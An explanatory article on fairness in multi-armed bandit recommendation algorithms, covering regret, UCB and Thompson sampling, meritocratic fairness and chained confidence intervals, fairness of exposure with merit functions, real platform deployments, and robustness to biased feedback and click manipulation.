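# Fairness in Multi-Armed Bandits and Recommendation Algorithms

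## Bandit algorithms and the people they affect

A multi-armed bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs are initially unknown, using the result of each choice to improve the next. Recommender systems, which pick the songs, videos, products or news stories a person sees, are among its main uses. Such an algorithm distributes attention, and sometimes income, while it learns. Researchers have therefore proposed several definitions of what it means to do this fairly, but these definitions do not agree.

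Multi-armed bandits are named after slot machines, which are known as "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of identical-looking machines can learn which ones pay well only by spending money on them. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the first serious application was designing drug trials that yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

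### The bandit problem

The basic bandit problem has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1. On a news site, the arms might be headlines, with a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. Each arm has a fixed expected reward, its long-run average, which the algorithm has to estimate from experience. In each round, it observes only the reward of the arm it picked.

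That last condition makes the problem hard. An algorithm that always shows the first headline collects no data on whether the second is better. So it has to both explore, by picking an arm to learn about it, and exploit, by picking the arm that looks best on the evidence so far. Exploring reduces the total reward whenever the arm turns out to be a poor one.

Regret measures that cost. Write μ(a) for the expected reward of arm a, μ* for the highest expected reward of any arm, and a_t for the arm that the algorithm picks in round t. Then

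R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)]

The first term is the total reward expected from always choosing the best arm, and the bracketed term is what the algorithm's actual choices were worth. If regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per round shrinks toward zero, which is the usual standard for a good algorithm. The formula includes only rewards, so an arm's share of the choices affects regret only through the reward those choices bring in.

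The running example is a site that has three items, A, B and C, and shows one of them to each user who arrives. A pleases a user with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.2, and a pleased user counts as a reward of 1. Showing B instead of A lowers the expected reward by 0.2, and showing C instead lowers it by 0.6. A site that always picked at random would average a reward of about 0.53 per round, and its regret over a million rounds would be roughly 267,000.

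### How the algorithms choose

The simplest approach is to try every arm a set number of times and then commit to the one with the best average. A slightly better one, epsilon-greedy, picks a random arm in a small fraction of rounds and the arm with the best average so far in the rest. Both explore on a fixed schedule regardless of the results, and Slivkins shows that their regret can grow about as fast as T to the power 2/3. Algorithms that adapt their exploration to the evidence reduce worst-case regret to about the square root of T.

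Upper-confidence-bound algorithms do this by optimistically treating each arm as if it were as good as it could still be, given the evidence. The standard version, UCB1, runs as follows.

1. Show every item once.
2. For each item, take its average reward so far and add a margin of √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times it has appeared.
3. Show the item with the highest total, record the result, and go back to step 2.

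An item can have the highest total of average plus margin because its average is high or because it has been shown so rarely that its margin is wide. Suppose T is a million, A has averaged 0.8 over 10,000 showings, and B has averaged 0.6 over 400. A's total is about 0.853 and B's is about 0.863, so the next user sees B. If B's average holds steady, about 34 more showings will narrow its margin enough for A to have the higher total again. C, with an average of 0.2 over 100 showings, has a total of about 0.73, so it is not shown yet.

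Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, relies on chance instead. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for rewards of 0 or 1 in three steps.

1. For each item, keep a probability distribution over its possible success rates. The usual start is a flat one, and each success or failure then shifts it and makes it narrower.
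2. Draw one number at random from each item's distribution.
3. Show the item with the highest draw, and update its distribution with the result.

Exploration declines automatically as evidence accumulates. After ten showings each, with eight successes for A and six for B, B's draw beats A's about 18 percent of the time. After a hundred showings each with the same success rates, that happens roughly one time in a thousand.

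### Winner takes all

Left to run, either algorithm ends up showing A almost always. Slivkins's analysis of UCB1 shows that, with very high probability, an arm whose expected reward is Δ below the best gets at most about 8 ln T / Δ² of T rounds. Over a million rounds, that limits B to about 2,800 showings and C to about 300. A gets at least 99.7 percent of the exposure, and the average reward is more than 0.799 per round, out of a possible 0.8. Over ten million rounds, B's limit rises only to about 3,200.

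B pleases three users for every four whom A pleases, but it receives less than a third of one percent of the showings. If B were closer to A, its share would still shrink toward zero, only more slowly. At a success rate of 0.75, B could get at most 44,000 of the million showings, which is still under 5 percent. The algorithm is working as intended. If the site reserved a tenth of all rounds for B, it would lose 0.02 per round indefinitely, or 20,000 over the million rounds, whereas UCB1 loses fewer than 750 in total. No algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, can give B a constant share of the showings.

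In *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) object mainly to this outcome. They imagine a website that uses a bandit algorithm to promote new music albums on its front page. The algorithm soon finds the album with the highest click rate and keeps displaying it even if others are almost as good, which creates superstars and "may drive many deserving artists out of business". They propose giving each option exposure in proportion to its merit.

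### Users who differ

The basic problem assumes that all users come from the same population. A contextual bandit algorithm observes context before choosing, such as the user's location, device or past behavior, and learns which arm to choose in each context. Suppose that A pleases everyone in one half of the site's users and 60 percent of the other half, while B pleases 40 percent of the first half and 80 percent of the second. The overall rates are still 0.8 and 0.6. An algorithm that can tell the halves apart will show A to the first and B to the second, so B gets half the exposure and the average reward rises to 0.9.

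Linear bandits use what they learn about one arm to estimate the rewards of others. They describe each arm, or each pairing of arm and user, by a list of d numbers, and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that the algorithm must learn. The result of showing one item therefore informs the estimates for all items with similar features. LinUCB, the best-known method of this kind, combines the linear estimate with an upper confidence bound. Linear bandits can estimate a new item's reward before anyone has seen it, but the estimate depends on how similar items have performed.

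Personalization weakens the winner-takes-all effect across a whole audience. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees at the time, analyzed an experiment on more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received each improvement as it came out. The improvements moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5 percent of titles toward moderately popular ones, and viewing hours rose by 0.37 percent. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and by 1.2 percent for plays. The least popular half of the catalog gained almost nothing. Netflix was testing updates to its ranking models, not a bandit algorithm, so the result bears on personalization in general. It also leaves open what happens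 within one person's feed. Wang and colleagues see the same effect there when a news recommender learns which type of article a reader is most likely to open and then offers little else.

### Bandits on large platforms

Several very large services use bandit algorithms, usually for one decision within a larger system. Bandits are not the most common kind of recommender, however. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) notes that the neural networks now prevalent in the field typically include no exploration.

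*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a contextual bandit, live as of March 2025, that sets the balance of music and podcasts on Spotify's Home page. Spotify builds this page for more than 600 million users, and the bandit explores in 1.5 percent of cases, using the epsilon-greedy method. In May 2025, Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports company, extended to all its users a contextual bandit that arranges its catalog of contests, according to *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026). *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports a live test on a busy retail site in which LinUCB ordered the rows of recommendations on product pages. Clicks on the web version rose by 4.9 percent compared with a fixed order.

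The largest deployment is Google's. Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits*, use Thompson sampling to choose the still image that represents each of billions of short videos. They chose it over upper confidence bounds (UCB) because feedback arrives late, and until it does, UCB shows every simultaneous visitor the same image, whereas Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for each. Compared with a fixed frame from the middle of the video, Thompson sampling raised the rate of clicks that led to satisfied viewing by 1.72 percent. Choosing among the candidate images at random lowered it by 0.86 percent, a rough indication of how many such clicks are lost to undirected exploration.

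Pinterest has used a bandit to choose which new posts to try out among its more than half a billion users. It first used Thompson sampling and later moved to a score that starts from a model's prediction, as Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *PinEqualizer*.

### Arms, users and groups

These deployments differ in who stands to lose. Google's arms are frames from a single video, and the video's creator gains whichever frame wins. Spotify's arms are mixtures of content types rather than individual creators' work, though a shift toward podcasts does take some listeners' attention away from musicians. On Pinterest, each arm is a person's post, so that person can lose exposure when the algorithm favors other posts.

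When an arm is a product, fairness is owed to the people who make or sell it. Wang and colleagues name sellers, artists and writers, who need exposure to get sales, streams or readers. If the algorithm treats them unfairly, they lose attention and income, and these losses build up over many rounds. The harm also depends on who owns the products. If one record label released both A and B, it may lose very little when B almost disappears from recommendations, but B's singer is still harmed.

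In other cases, the arm is a person. Employers choosing among job applicants face a bandit problem if they can learn how well someone works only by hiring them, and *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) lists online labor markets that assign workers to tasks among the applications. Here, being passed over is itself the harm. A song that isn't recommended to one listener can be recommended to the next, but an applicant may get only one round, so a policy that treats people evenly on average over a million rounds does little for an applicant it rejects. A song's expected reward also summarizes how listeners respond to it, while an applicant's is a judgment of that person's worth to someone else, perhaps based on little evidence.

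Users have a different kind of claim, because they receive whatever the algorithm picks. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) note in *Competing Bandits* that users are both customers and sources of data, so exploration may worsen the service for current users while improving it later. Even without exploration, a system can perform well on average and still serve some people badly. If the algorithm cannot distinguish the two halves of the audience in the earlier example, it settles on A for everyone, and the second half gets an item that pleases 60 percent of them when B would have pleased 80 percent.

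Unfairness can also affect groups of arms or users. Gudmundsson and colleagues found a "rich-get-richer effect" on Pinterest that favored established content providers over new entrants, a pattern that comparing any two posts might miss. Designers partly decide how much of a trial newcomers get. Zhao and colleagues at the games platform Roblox note that the usual flat starting distribution in Thompson sampling assigns a new arm a 50 percent chance of success, far above what most content achieves. They replaced it with one that gives the newcomer's draw a set probability of beating the current leader's, and tested 3 and 10 percent. Their arms were game thumbnails, but if they had been sellers or job applicants, that setting would have determined how much of a chance every newcomer received.

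## Meritocratic fairness: never favoring a worse option

When a bandit algorithm tries a new arm, it may pass over a better one. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) opened the study of fairness in bandits with a rule against this. The rule, intended for decisions about loans, jobs and college places, is that a decision-maker should never prefer one applicant to another who is at least as well qualified. The best possible policy obeys the rule because it always picks the best arm, but obeying it while still learning which arm is best is much harder.

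### What the rule requires

As before, μ(a) is the expected reward of arm a. Write p_t(a) for the probability with which the algorithm chooses that arm in round t, given everything observed so far. The designer also sets δ, a small permitted chance of failure. An algorithm is δ-fair if, whatever the arms' rewards, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the following holds for every pair of arms a and b in every round:

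p_t(a) > p_t(b) only if μ(a) > μ(b)

A single violation anywhere in the run counts as a failure. The condition applies to each arm's probability of being chosen. Arms with equal expected rewards must have equal probabilities, so a fair lottery between two such arms is acceptable even though one of them loses. A better arm may be more likely to be chosen than a worse one, but it doesn't have to be.

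A site therefore satisfies the rule perfectly if it picks at random among items A, B and C forever, or if it already has their true success rates and always shows A. The rule is difficult to satisfy when an algorithm has some evidence about the ranking but not enough to determine it.

*Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses the term "meritocratic fairness" for a different rule, which selects arms in proportion to their merit.

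### Why ordinary algorithms break it

UCB1 violates the rule by design. In the earlier example, B's wider margin put it ahead, so the next user saw B with probability 1 and A with probability 0, although A is better. If the averages stay at their true values, UCB1 passes over A about 730 times in a million rounds.

Thompson sampling chooses randomly, but it changes the probabilities on slight evidence. After ten showings each, B will have had more successes than A about one time in ten. The algorithm will then favor B, which happens far more often than any reasonable δ allows.

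The lost reward is small in both cases, so regret barely reflects the problem. In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) instead count mistreated applicants, meaning those an employer turns down while hiring someone less qualified in the same round. Under an algorithm with low regret, the fraction of rounds that are unfair approaches zero, but the number of mistreated applicants can still be large.

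### Chained intervals

Joseph and colleagues proposed FairBandits, an algorithm that keeps a confidence interval for each arm, which is a range that very probably contains the arm's expected reward. The algorithm favors one arm over another only when the intervals justify it.

1. Start with every arm active and give each the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Find the active arm whose interval has the highest upper end.
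3. Call two arms linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them.
4. Keep the arms chained to the one found in step 2, and drop the others permanently.
5. Pick one of the remaining arms, all with equal probability, and observe the reward.
6. Recalculate that arm's interval as its average reward plus or minus √(ln(π²(t+1)²/3δ) / 2n), where n is the number of times it has been picked, and return to step 2.

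Suppose that four arms have reached the following intervals.

| Arm | Interval | Overlaps with | Probability of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Arm 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.75 | Arms 1 and 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Arm 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 0.3 | None | 0 |

Arm 1 is clearly better than arm 3, since its interval begins at 0.7 and arm 3's ends at 0.6, but the algorithm must still pick them with equal probability because of arm 2. Arms 1 and 2 might both have an expected reward of 0.72, in which case favoring either would be unfair. Arms 2 and 3 might both be at 0.58, so they need equal probabilities too. Arm 2 can't have both values, but the data don't rule out either, and the algorithm has to be fair in both cases. If the true expected rewards lie at the midpoints of the intervals, choosing among the three arms with equal probability loses an average of 0.15 in reward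 per round compared with always picking arm 1.

The algorithm is fair because the intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all contain the true values in every round. When they do, every dropped arm is strictly worse than every active one, and the active arms are all equally likely to be chosen.

Fairness adds a modest amount of regret on the site with A, B and C. If δ is 0.001 and the averages again stay at their true values, C drops out after about 800 rounds, and A and B share the showings equally until about round 2,650. Total regret is about 400, compared with about 180 for UCB1 under the same assumption, and the fair algorithm never favors an item over a better one.

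### The cost of many arms

With K arms, FairBandits has a regret over T rounds of at most

R(T) = O(√(K³ T ln(TK/δ)))

when δ is below 1/√T. The O means "at most a constant times". Without the fairness rule, worst-case regret is about √(KT), so fairness can multiply it by roughly K.

The extra factor comes from the chains. After t rounds of uniform choice, each arm has been picked about t/K times, so its confidence interval is roughly √(K/t) wide. A chain can contain all K arms, so its worst arm may be K such widths below the best. Adding up these losses over T rounds gives √(K³T), ignoring logarithms. The bound is therefore useful only once T exceeds about K³, which, ignoring constants, is 1,000 rounds for 10 arms and a million for 100. UCB's bound becomes useful after only about K rounds.

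Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can avoid the cubic dependence of FairBandits. In their construction, arm i has an expected reward of either 1/3 + i/(3K) or 1/3 + (i+1)/(3K), with equal probability, so two neighboring arms have the same expected reward with probability 1/4. A fair algorithm must treat neighbors alike until it has ruled out equality, and since every arm has a neighbor, it must treat all K arms alike.

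Telling apart two values that differ by only 1/(3K) takes about K² observations of an arm. If the algorithm chooses uniformly, it observes each arm about once every K rounds, so it needs about K³ rounds. During those rounds, the average reward is about 1/2, although the best arm's average reward is at least 2/3. The result also holds for a weaker rule that only requires equal treatment of arms with exactly equal rewards.

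### Fairness and "Knows What It Knows" learning

In the contextual version, each arm stands for a population, and the context describes the person who applies from that population each round. Each population has its own unknown function from context to expected reward, because the same exam score may predict different performance for a student with private tutors than for one without. The rule compares the individuals who are present and doesn't require choosing equal numbers from each population.

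Joseph and colleagues showed that the performance lost to fairness here depends on how hard the functions are to learn in a framework called "Knows What It Knows", or KWIK. For each case it faces, a KWIK learner must either predict the true value to within a small distance ε or answer "I don't know", after which it receives a noisy observation of that value. A good learner answers "I don't know" only a limited number of times, whatever the sequence of cases.

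A KWIK learner can be turned into a fair bandit algorithm by giving each arm its own copy. If any copy outputs "I don't know", the algorithm chooses uniformly among all the arms. If every copy makes a prediction, the algorithm builds an interval extending ε on either side of each prediction and chooses uniformly among the arms in the top chain.

The conversion also works in reverse, using a fair algorithm to estimate an unknown value through an artificial problem with two arms. The first arm pays the unknown value on average, and the second pays an amount that can be set to 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1. A fair algorithm may favor the first arm only if the second pays less, and the second only if it pays more. The unknown value therefore lies between the highest level at which the algorithm favors the first arm and the lowest at which it favors the second. If the algorithm gives both arms equal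 probability at two or more levels, the answer is "I don't know". The arms must differ in value at one of those levels, so treating them equally there loses reward, and an algorithm with low regret can't do this often.

This equivalence implies that fair learning is practical for some kinds of reward function and impractical for others. When expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, a fair algorithm's regret grows polynomially with d. Regret grows much faster when the reward depends on a conjunction, a set of conditions that must all be true. For example, suppose that a lender has d yes-or-no facts about each loan applicant, and that an applicant repays exactly when certain facts are all true, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. The lender doesn't know which facts determine repayment.

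An unconstrained algorithm can begin by assuming that all d facts matter, then cross off any that was false for someone who repaid. Its regret is at most about K²d. It breaks the fairness rule because it may turn down a good applicant who lacks an irrelevant qualification while accepting an equally good one who has it. For small enough δ, every fair algorithm has a worst-case regret on the order of 2^d. With two populations and 20 facts, K²d is 80 and 2^d is more than a million, ignoring constants.

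### Larger pools and continuous choices

The first model assumed one applicant from each population and one choice per round. In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph and colleagues dropped both restrictions. Up to K people apply in each round, in any mixture of groups, and a single linear function of d features determines everyone's expected reward. An employer who must hire exactly m people takes whole chains from the top down, then holds a lottery within the first chain that doesn't fit. An employer with no limit needs no lottery and hires everyone chained to any applicant whose reward might be positive.

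Ignoring logarithms, regret is at most about dKj√T, where j is 1 for a single hire, m for a fixed number of hires, and K when there is no limit. Ignoring constants as well, the new guarantee for ten populations with ten features each becomes informative after about a million rounds, down from a billion.

Some problems have infinitely many options, such as every point in a square. A linear reward is highest at a corner, so the algorithm compares the two corners that look best. It picks the better one if their confidence intervals don't overlap, and otherwise picks a random point from the whole square. Its regret grows as log T / Δ², where Δ is the difference in reward between the best corner and the next. On some instances, no fair algorithm can get its regret below about 1/Δ.

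If the options form a circle, fair learning fails completely, because every point has neighbors with almost the same reward and this chain of neighbors runs all the way around. A fair algorithm has to choose at random forever, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Ordinary linear bandit algorithms can learn on the same circle.

### Uniform fairness under attack

In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, Zhang and Wang (2026) achieve fairness with much less lost reward by making stronger assumptions. The arms are a fixed set, such as the creators on a video platform. The context is the arriving viewer, drawn independently each time from the same population. For linear rewards, they also assume that near-ties between creators are rare and that each creator is clearly the best choice for some viewers.

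Zhang and Wang's guarantee is also stronger, because it requires fairness for every possible viewer in every round, including types who never show up, whereas Joseph and colleagues require it only for the contexts that occur. With linear rewards, the regret of Zhang and Wang's algorithm grows as log²T, compared with log T without a fairness rule, and they proved that no fair algorithm can do better. Over a million rounds, the extra logarithm is a factor of about 14. These bounds treat the number of arms as fixed, and their assumptions exclude the ladder, so the cubic result still holds.

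A creator can also gain exposure by manipulating clicks or ratings. Zhang and Wang give an attacker a budget C, which limits the total change to observed rewards over the whole run. One attack targets viewers for whom two creators are equally good. The attacker corrupts early results so that the algorithm favors one creator in a constant fraction of all later rounds, and the budget needed grows only as a power of log T. Because both creators please those viewers equally, regret stays at the same order, so a platform that monitored only its total reward could miss the attack. A second attack, with a similarly small budget, causes lasting unfairness and makes regret grow in proportion to T.

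The defense lengthens the initial period of random choice in proportion to C and requires larger differences before favoring anyone. This restores fairness, with regret of log²T + C for linear rewards, which is again the best possible order. The designer has to know C in advance, which is difficult when the attacker is unknown.

In simulations with ten arms and 5,000 rounds, the fair linear algorithm made far fewer unfair choices than greedy and confidence-bound methods, with comparable regret. When an attacker with a budget of 200 could target five arms, the fair algorithm performed much worse over 10,000 rounds, while the robust version had much lower regret and made fewer unfair choices. Zhang and Wang saw the same pattern when they assigned 6,497 real wines to three imaginary sales agents, with profits calculated from the wines' quality scores. These tests counted violations only in contexts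 that came up, so they don't test the guarantee of fairness in every possible context.

### After the ranking is settled

One objection is that the rule protects an arm only while its rank is in doubt. In the running example, the algorithm shows only A from about round 2,650 onward. In the long run, B does even worse than under UCB1, which still shows it occasionally.

In reply, Joseph and colleagues call their condition "weakly meritocratic" and present it as a minimum that a fair algorithm must meet, not a complete account of fairness. The condition doesn't require showing only A; the algorithm does that to maximize reward. Once the ranking is known, showing A, B and C 50, 37.5 and 12.5 percent of the time, in proportion to their success rates, would also satisfy the condition.

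FairBandits also treats nearly equal options equally for a long time. If B's success rate were 0.79, one percentage point below A's, the algorithm would still split showings evenly between them after a million rounds, losing about 5,000 in reward. But that difference would eventually reduce B's share from half to zero. Although the rule doesn't cause this problem, as the reply shows, it also does nothing to fix it. Later definitions, such as proportional exposure and calibrated fairness, therefore specify how large each share should be.

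### Long lotteries

The second objection is practical. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, ran a chaining algorithm for 1,000 rounds with different numbers of arms. As the number of arms increased, the intervals linked up, the choices became almost random, and regret rose sharply. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, consider the rule too stringent when the number of rounds is limited. They note that an earlier scheme to pay employers to follow it would need an impractically large budget.

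The lotteries are also hard to defend to some of the people in them. Arm 1 in the table is demonstrably better than arm 3 but has the same chance of being picked. If the arms were job applicants, the first applicant could reasonably complain that the employer was ignoring evidence it already had.

The lower bound applies to every fair algorithm, so a better algorithm can't solve this. The alternative is to relax the rule, for example by permitting a small fraction of unfair rounds. Joseph and colleagues warn that this could allow discrimination against a correspondingly small population. If one percent of rounds could be unfair, a group that made up one percent of applicants might bear all the unfairness. They also describe a milder relaxation, which compares only people from different groups.

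The warning is persuasive for loans and jobs, where each rejection matters to the person rejected. It is less persuasive for a catalog of 10,000 songs, where a single rejection does little harm and K³ is a trillion rounds. Meritocratic fairness is most practical with a few categories of applicants, or when features let one result inform many estimates, as in the linear models.

### Biased and missing measurements

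The rule defines merit as expected reward, so it depends on the reward being measured correctly. If interviewers mark down everyone in one group by 0.3, a worker who would succeed 80 percent of the time scores 0.5 and ranks below a worker from another group who scores 0.6. Chaining treats the two equally at first, but as the intervals narrow, it settles on the wrong order with high confidence. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't correct for biased data. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) points out that if such bias puts the wrong candidate on top, an uncorrected linear bandit algorithm has regret proportional to T.

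Schumann and colleagues try to estimate the bias and remove it. In their main example, a lender soon sees a down payment, which may reflect bias, but must wait years to learn whether the borrower repays. They assume that the groups are equally good on average, so any difference between the groups' average measured rewards must be bias. Their algorithm's regret, measured against the true rewards, grows as T^(2/3).

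In simulations, half of the ten arms belonged to the group with distorted rewards, and the new algorithm chose those arms about half the time after its initial exploration. Interval chaining chose them less often as the bias increased. The new algorithm also produced nearly equal shares on two real datasets, but these had no unbiased outcomes to check the result against.

This approach depends on the assumption that the groups are equal. A gap in measured rewards can come from biased measurement or from a real difference, and it's impossible to tell which from the measurements alone. One of the real-world datasets recorded household incomes in the Philippines, where households headed by women often earned more. Schumann and colleagues attribute this mainly to women working abroad. If so, the algorithm would have treated a real difference in income as an error.

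Measurements can also be missing altogether. In Komiyama and Noda's model, a series of firms each hire one worker, using shared records of all past hires to predict skill separately for each group. No firm is prejudiced, but each wants the best worker for itself. If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, later firms avoid the group and never collect the data that would correct the low estimate. When two similar groups are equal in size, the total loss grows only as about the square root of the number of hires, but when their sizes differ, it grows almost in proportion to that number.

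Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing hires from groups about which little is known until there is enough data. They also study the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each job. The rule prevents permanent underestimation of minority candidates but can block skilled majority candidates, so they recommend it only as a temporary measure.

Meritocratic fairness handles missing data better than biased data. An arm with no observations has an interval from 0 to 1, which overlaps every other interval, so FairBandits has to give it the same chance as the leading arms until there is evidence against it. These lotteries, which seem wasteful in the second objection, keep a group from being ruled out after a few bad results. They can still select worse options, and a firm that hires only once gains nothing from what later firms learn. Biased measurements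 are harder to correct because each new observation repeats the error.

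## Fairness of exposure: attention in proportion to merit

Under meritocratic fairness, arm B may lose all its exposure once the algorithm is sure that arm A is better. Fairness of exposure prevents this by giving every arm a share of exposure proportional to what it deserves. If B deserves three quarters as much as A, it gets three quarters as many showings. The designer has to decide what an arm deserves, and that choice largely determines the result.

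### From search rankings to bandits

The idea comes from research on search engines, which normally sort results by how likely each one is to be relevant. People look mostly at the top of a list, so a small difference in relevance can become a large difference in attention. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give the example of six applicants for a software job. Three men are relevant to 80, 79 and 78 percent of employers, and three women to 77, 76 and 75 percent. On a standard assumption, attention falls with position j as 1/log(1 + j). If the top position counts as 1, the men average 0.71 and the women 0.39. A gap of 0.03 in relevance therefore leaves the women with about 45 percent less exposure. (Singh and Joachims put it at 30 percent, which is closer to the difference between the two averages than to their ratio.)

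They propose choosing the ranking by lottery. An item's exposure is the average attention it would get over the positions the lottery might give it. One of their constraints makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance, and a linear program finds the lottery that serves searchers best under that constraint. When candidates are close in relevance, fairness can reduce ranking quality very little. In the job example, even giving both groups equal exposure lowered a standard quality score only from 3.819 to 3.803.

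Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, applied the same principle to individuals. No single list can give two equally relevant people the same attention, so they looked at a series of lists. They added up the attention each individual received and the attention each deserved, and measured unfairness as the total difference. They tested this on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, assuming that the top listing got all the attention. Sorting by rating made unfairness grow steadily. Reordering with no limit on lost quality brought it back almost to zero about once every n rankings, where n is the number of listings.

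Both methods assume the relevance scores are known. A bandit algorithm has to learn them from the same exposure it allocates, and Wang and colleagues developed a way to do this fairly.

### The fair policy

In the bandit version, an arm's exposure is the probability that the algorithm picks it. Its merit is f(μ(a)), where the merit function f turns the expected reward μ(a) into a positive number. A policy π* is fair if, for every pair of arms a and b,

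π*(a) / f(μ(a)) = π*(b) / f(μ(b))

Only one policy satisfies this, because the condition fixes the ratio between any two arms and the probabilities must add up to 1:

π*(a) = f(μ(a)) / [f(μ(1)) + f(μ(2)) + … + f(μ(K))]

The simplest choice for the site with items A, B and C is to let merit equal expected reward. The merits are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which add to 1.6, so A gets half of the showings. Other merit functions divide the showings differently.

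| Merit function | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every item | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.53 |
| √μ | 42.3% | 36.6% | 21.1% | 0.60 |
| μ | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.65 |
| μ² | 61.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% | 0.71 |
| e^(10μ) | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 0.77 |
| No fairness rule (always A) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |

Small differences in merit now lead to small differences in exposure. If B's success rate were 0.79 and merit equaled expected reward, A would get 44.7 percent of the showings and B 44.1 percent.

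### Two kinds of regret

The fair policy earns less than always showing A, so ordinary regret would count fairness itself as a failure. Wang and colleagues instead compare the algorithm with the fair policy in two ways. Write π_t(a) for the probability of picking arm a in round t, and add up over all rounds and arms:

Reward regret: RR(T) = Σ_t Σ_a [π*(a) − π_t(a)] × μ(a)

Fairness regret: FR(T) = Σ_t Σ_a |π*(a) − π_t(a)|

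Reward regret and fairness regret are both necessary. Suppose that merit equals expected reward and the site always shows A for a million rounds. Its reward regret is −150,000, which looks excellent, but its fairness regret is 1,000,000. Choosing at random gives a reward regret of about 117,000 and a fairness regret of about 417,000.

Fairness regret compares probabilities in every round, which makes it stricter than Biega and colleagues' running totals. For example, a site could repeat a fixed cycle of eight showings, with four of A, three of B and one of C. Each item gets exactly its fair share over the cycle, so the difference between attention received and deserved returns to zero at the end. But in every round one item has a probability of 1 and the others have 0, so fairness regret rises by an average of 1.19 per round, which is more than if the site always showed A. The stricter measure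 makes sense when each round is a separate opportunity, such as a job opening. For a song that gets thousands of showings a day, the cycle seems just as fair as choosing at random in the same proportions.

### Learning the fair shares

Wang and colleagues adapted both of the standard bandit methods. The confidence-bound version, FairX-UCB, works as follows.

1. For each arm, take the average reward so far and an interval extending √(2 ln(4TK/δ) / n) to either side, where n is the number of times the algorithm has picked the arm.
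2. Consider all the expected rewards that fit inside these intervals, and find the combination for which the fair policy would earn the most.
3. Treat that combination as the truth, and give each arm a probability proportional to its merit.
4. Draw an arm with those probabilities, observe the reward, and return to step 1.

Step 2 is optimistic about the policy as a whole, which can require a pessimistic estimate for a weak arm. Suppose that merit equals expected reward and the intervals extend 0.05 to either side of the true success rates. The algorithm uses 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B, but 0.15 for C, because a higher estimate for C would take showings away from A and B. C's share drops to 9.1 percent, below the 12.5 percent it merits. This shortfall comes from the algorithm's uncertainty and disappears as the intervals narrow.

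Step 2 is also hard to compute exactly, so Wang and colleagues approximated it in their experiments. Their Thompson-sampling version, FairX-TS, skips that step. It makes the usual random draw for each arm, calculates the fair shares as if the draws were the true values, and picks an arm at random with those probabilities. Draws of 0.78, 0.65 and 0.22 would give A, B and C probabilities of 47.3, 39.4 and 13.3 percent, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would show A because it has the highest draw.

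With probability at least 1 − δ, FairX-UCB has a reward regret of order √(KT) and a fairness regret of order (L/γ)√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. L is the steepest slope of the merit function, and γ is its lowest value. FairX-TS has bounds of the same order, but only on average over problems drawn from an assumed normal distribution. In the linear versions, each arm has d features that change every round, so the fair shares change too. Reward regret is then of order d√T, and fairness regret is of order (L/γ)d√T with confidence bounds and (L/γ)√(dT) with Thompson sampling, again on average.

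In the proof, an error in an arm's estimated reward causes an error in its merit at most L times as large. Dividing the merit error by the merit, which is at least γ, gives the relative error in the arm's share. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, and adding up the errors over T rounds gives √(KT).

This bound grows more slowly with K than the √(K³T) of FairBandits, but the two use different fairness standards. Fairness regret allows a small error in every round, whereas a single wrong preference violates the meritocratic rule. Much of the exploration also comes from the fair policy itself, because it never stops picking any arm.

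The constants are large, however. For the three-item site, with merit equal to expected reward and never below 0.2, and with δ at 0.01, the proof guarantees a fairness regret of at most about 900,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000,000 for always showing A. The guarantee becomes useful over longer runs. After 100 million rounds, it is about a tenth of the regret from always showing A.

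### Merit functions that are too low or too steep

The bounds require that merit never falls below some positive γ and that its slope never exceeds some finite L. Wang and colleagues proved that if either condition is dropped, there are problems on which every algorithm has an expected fairness regret of at least 0.015T, or 15,000 over a million rounds.

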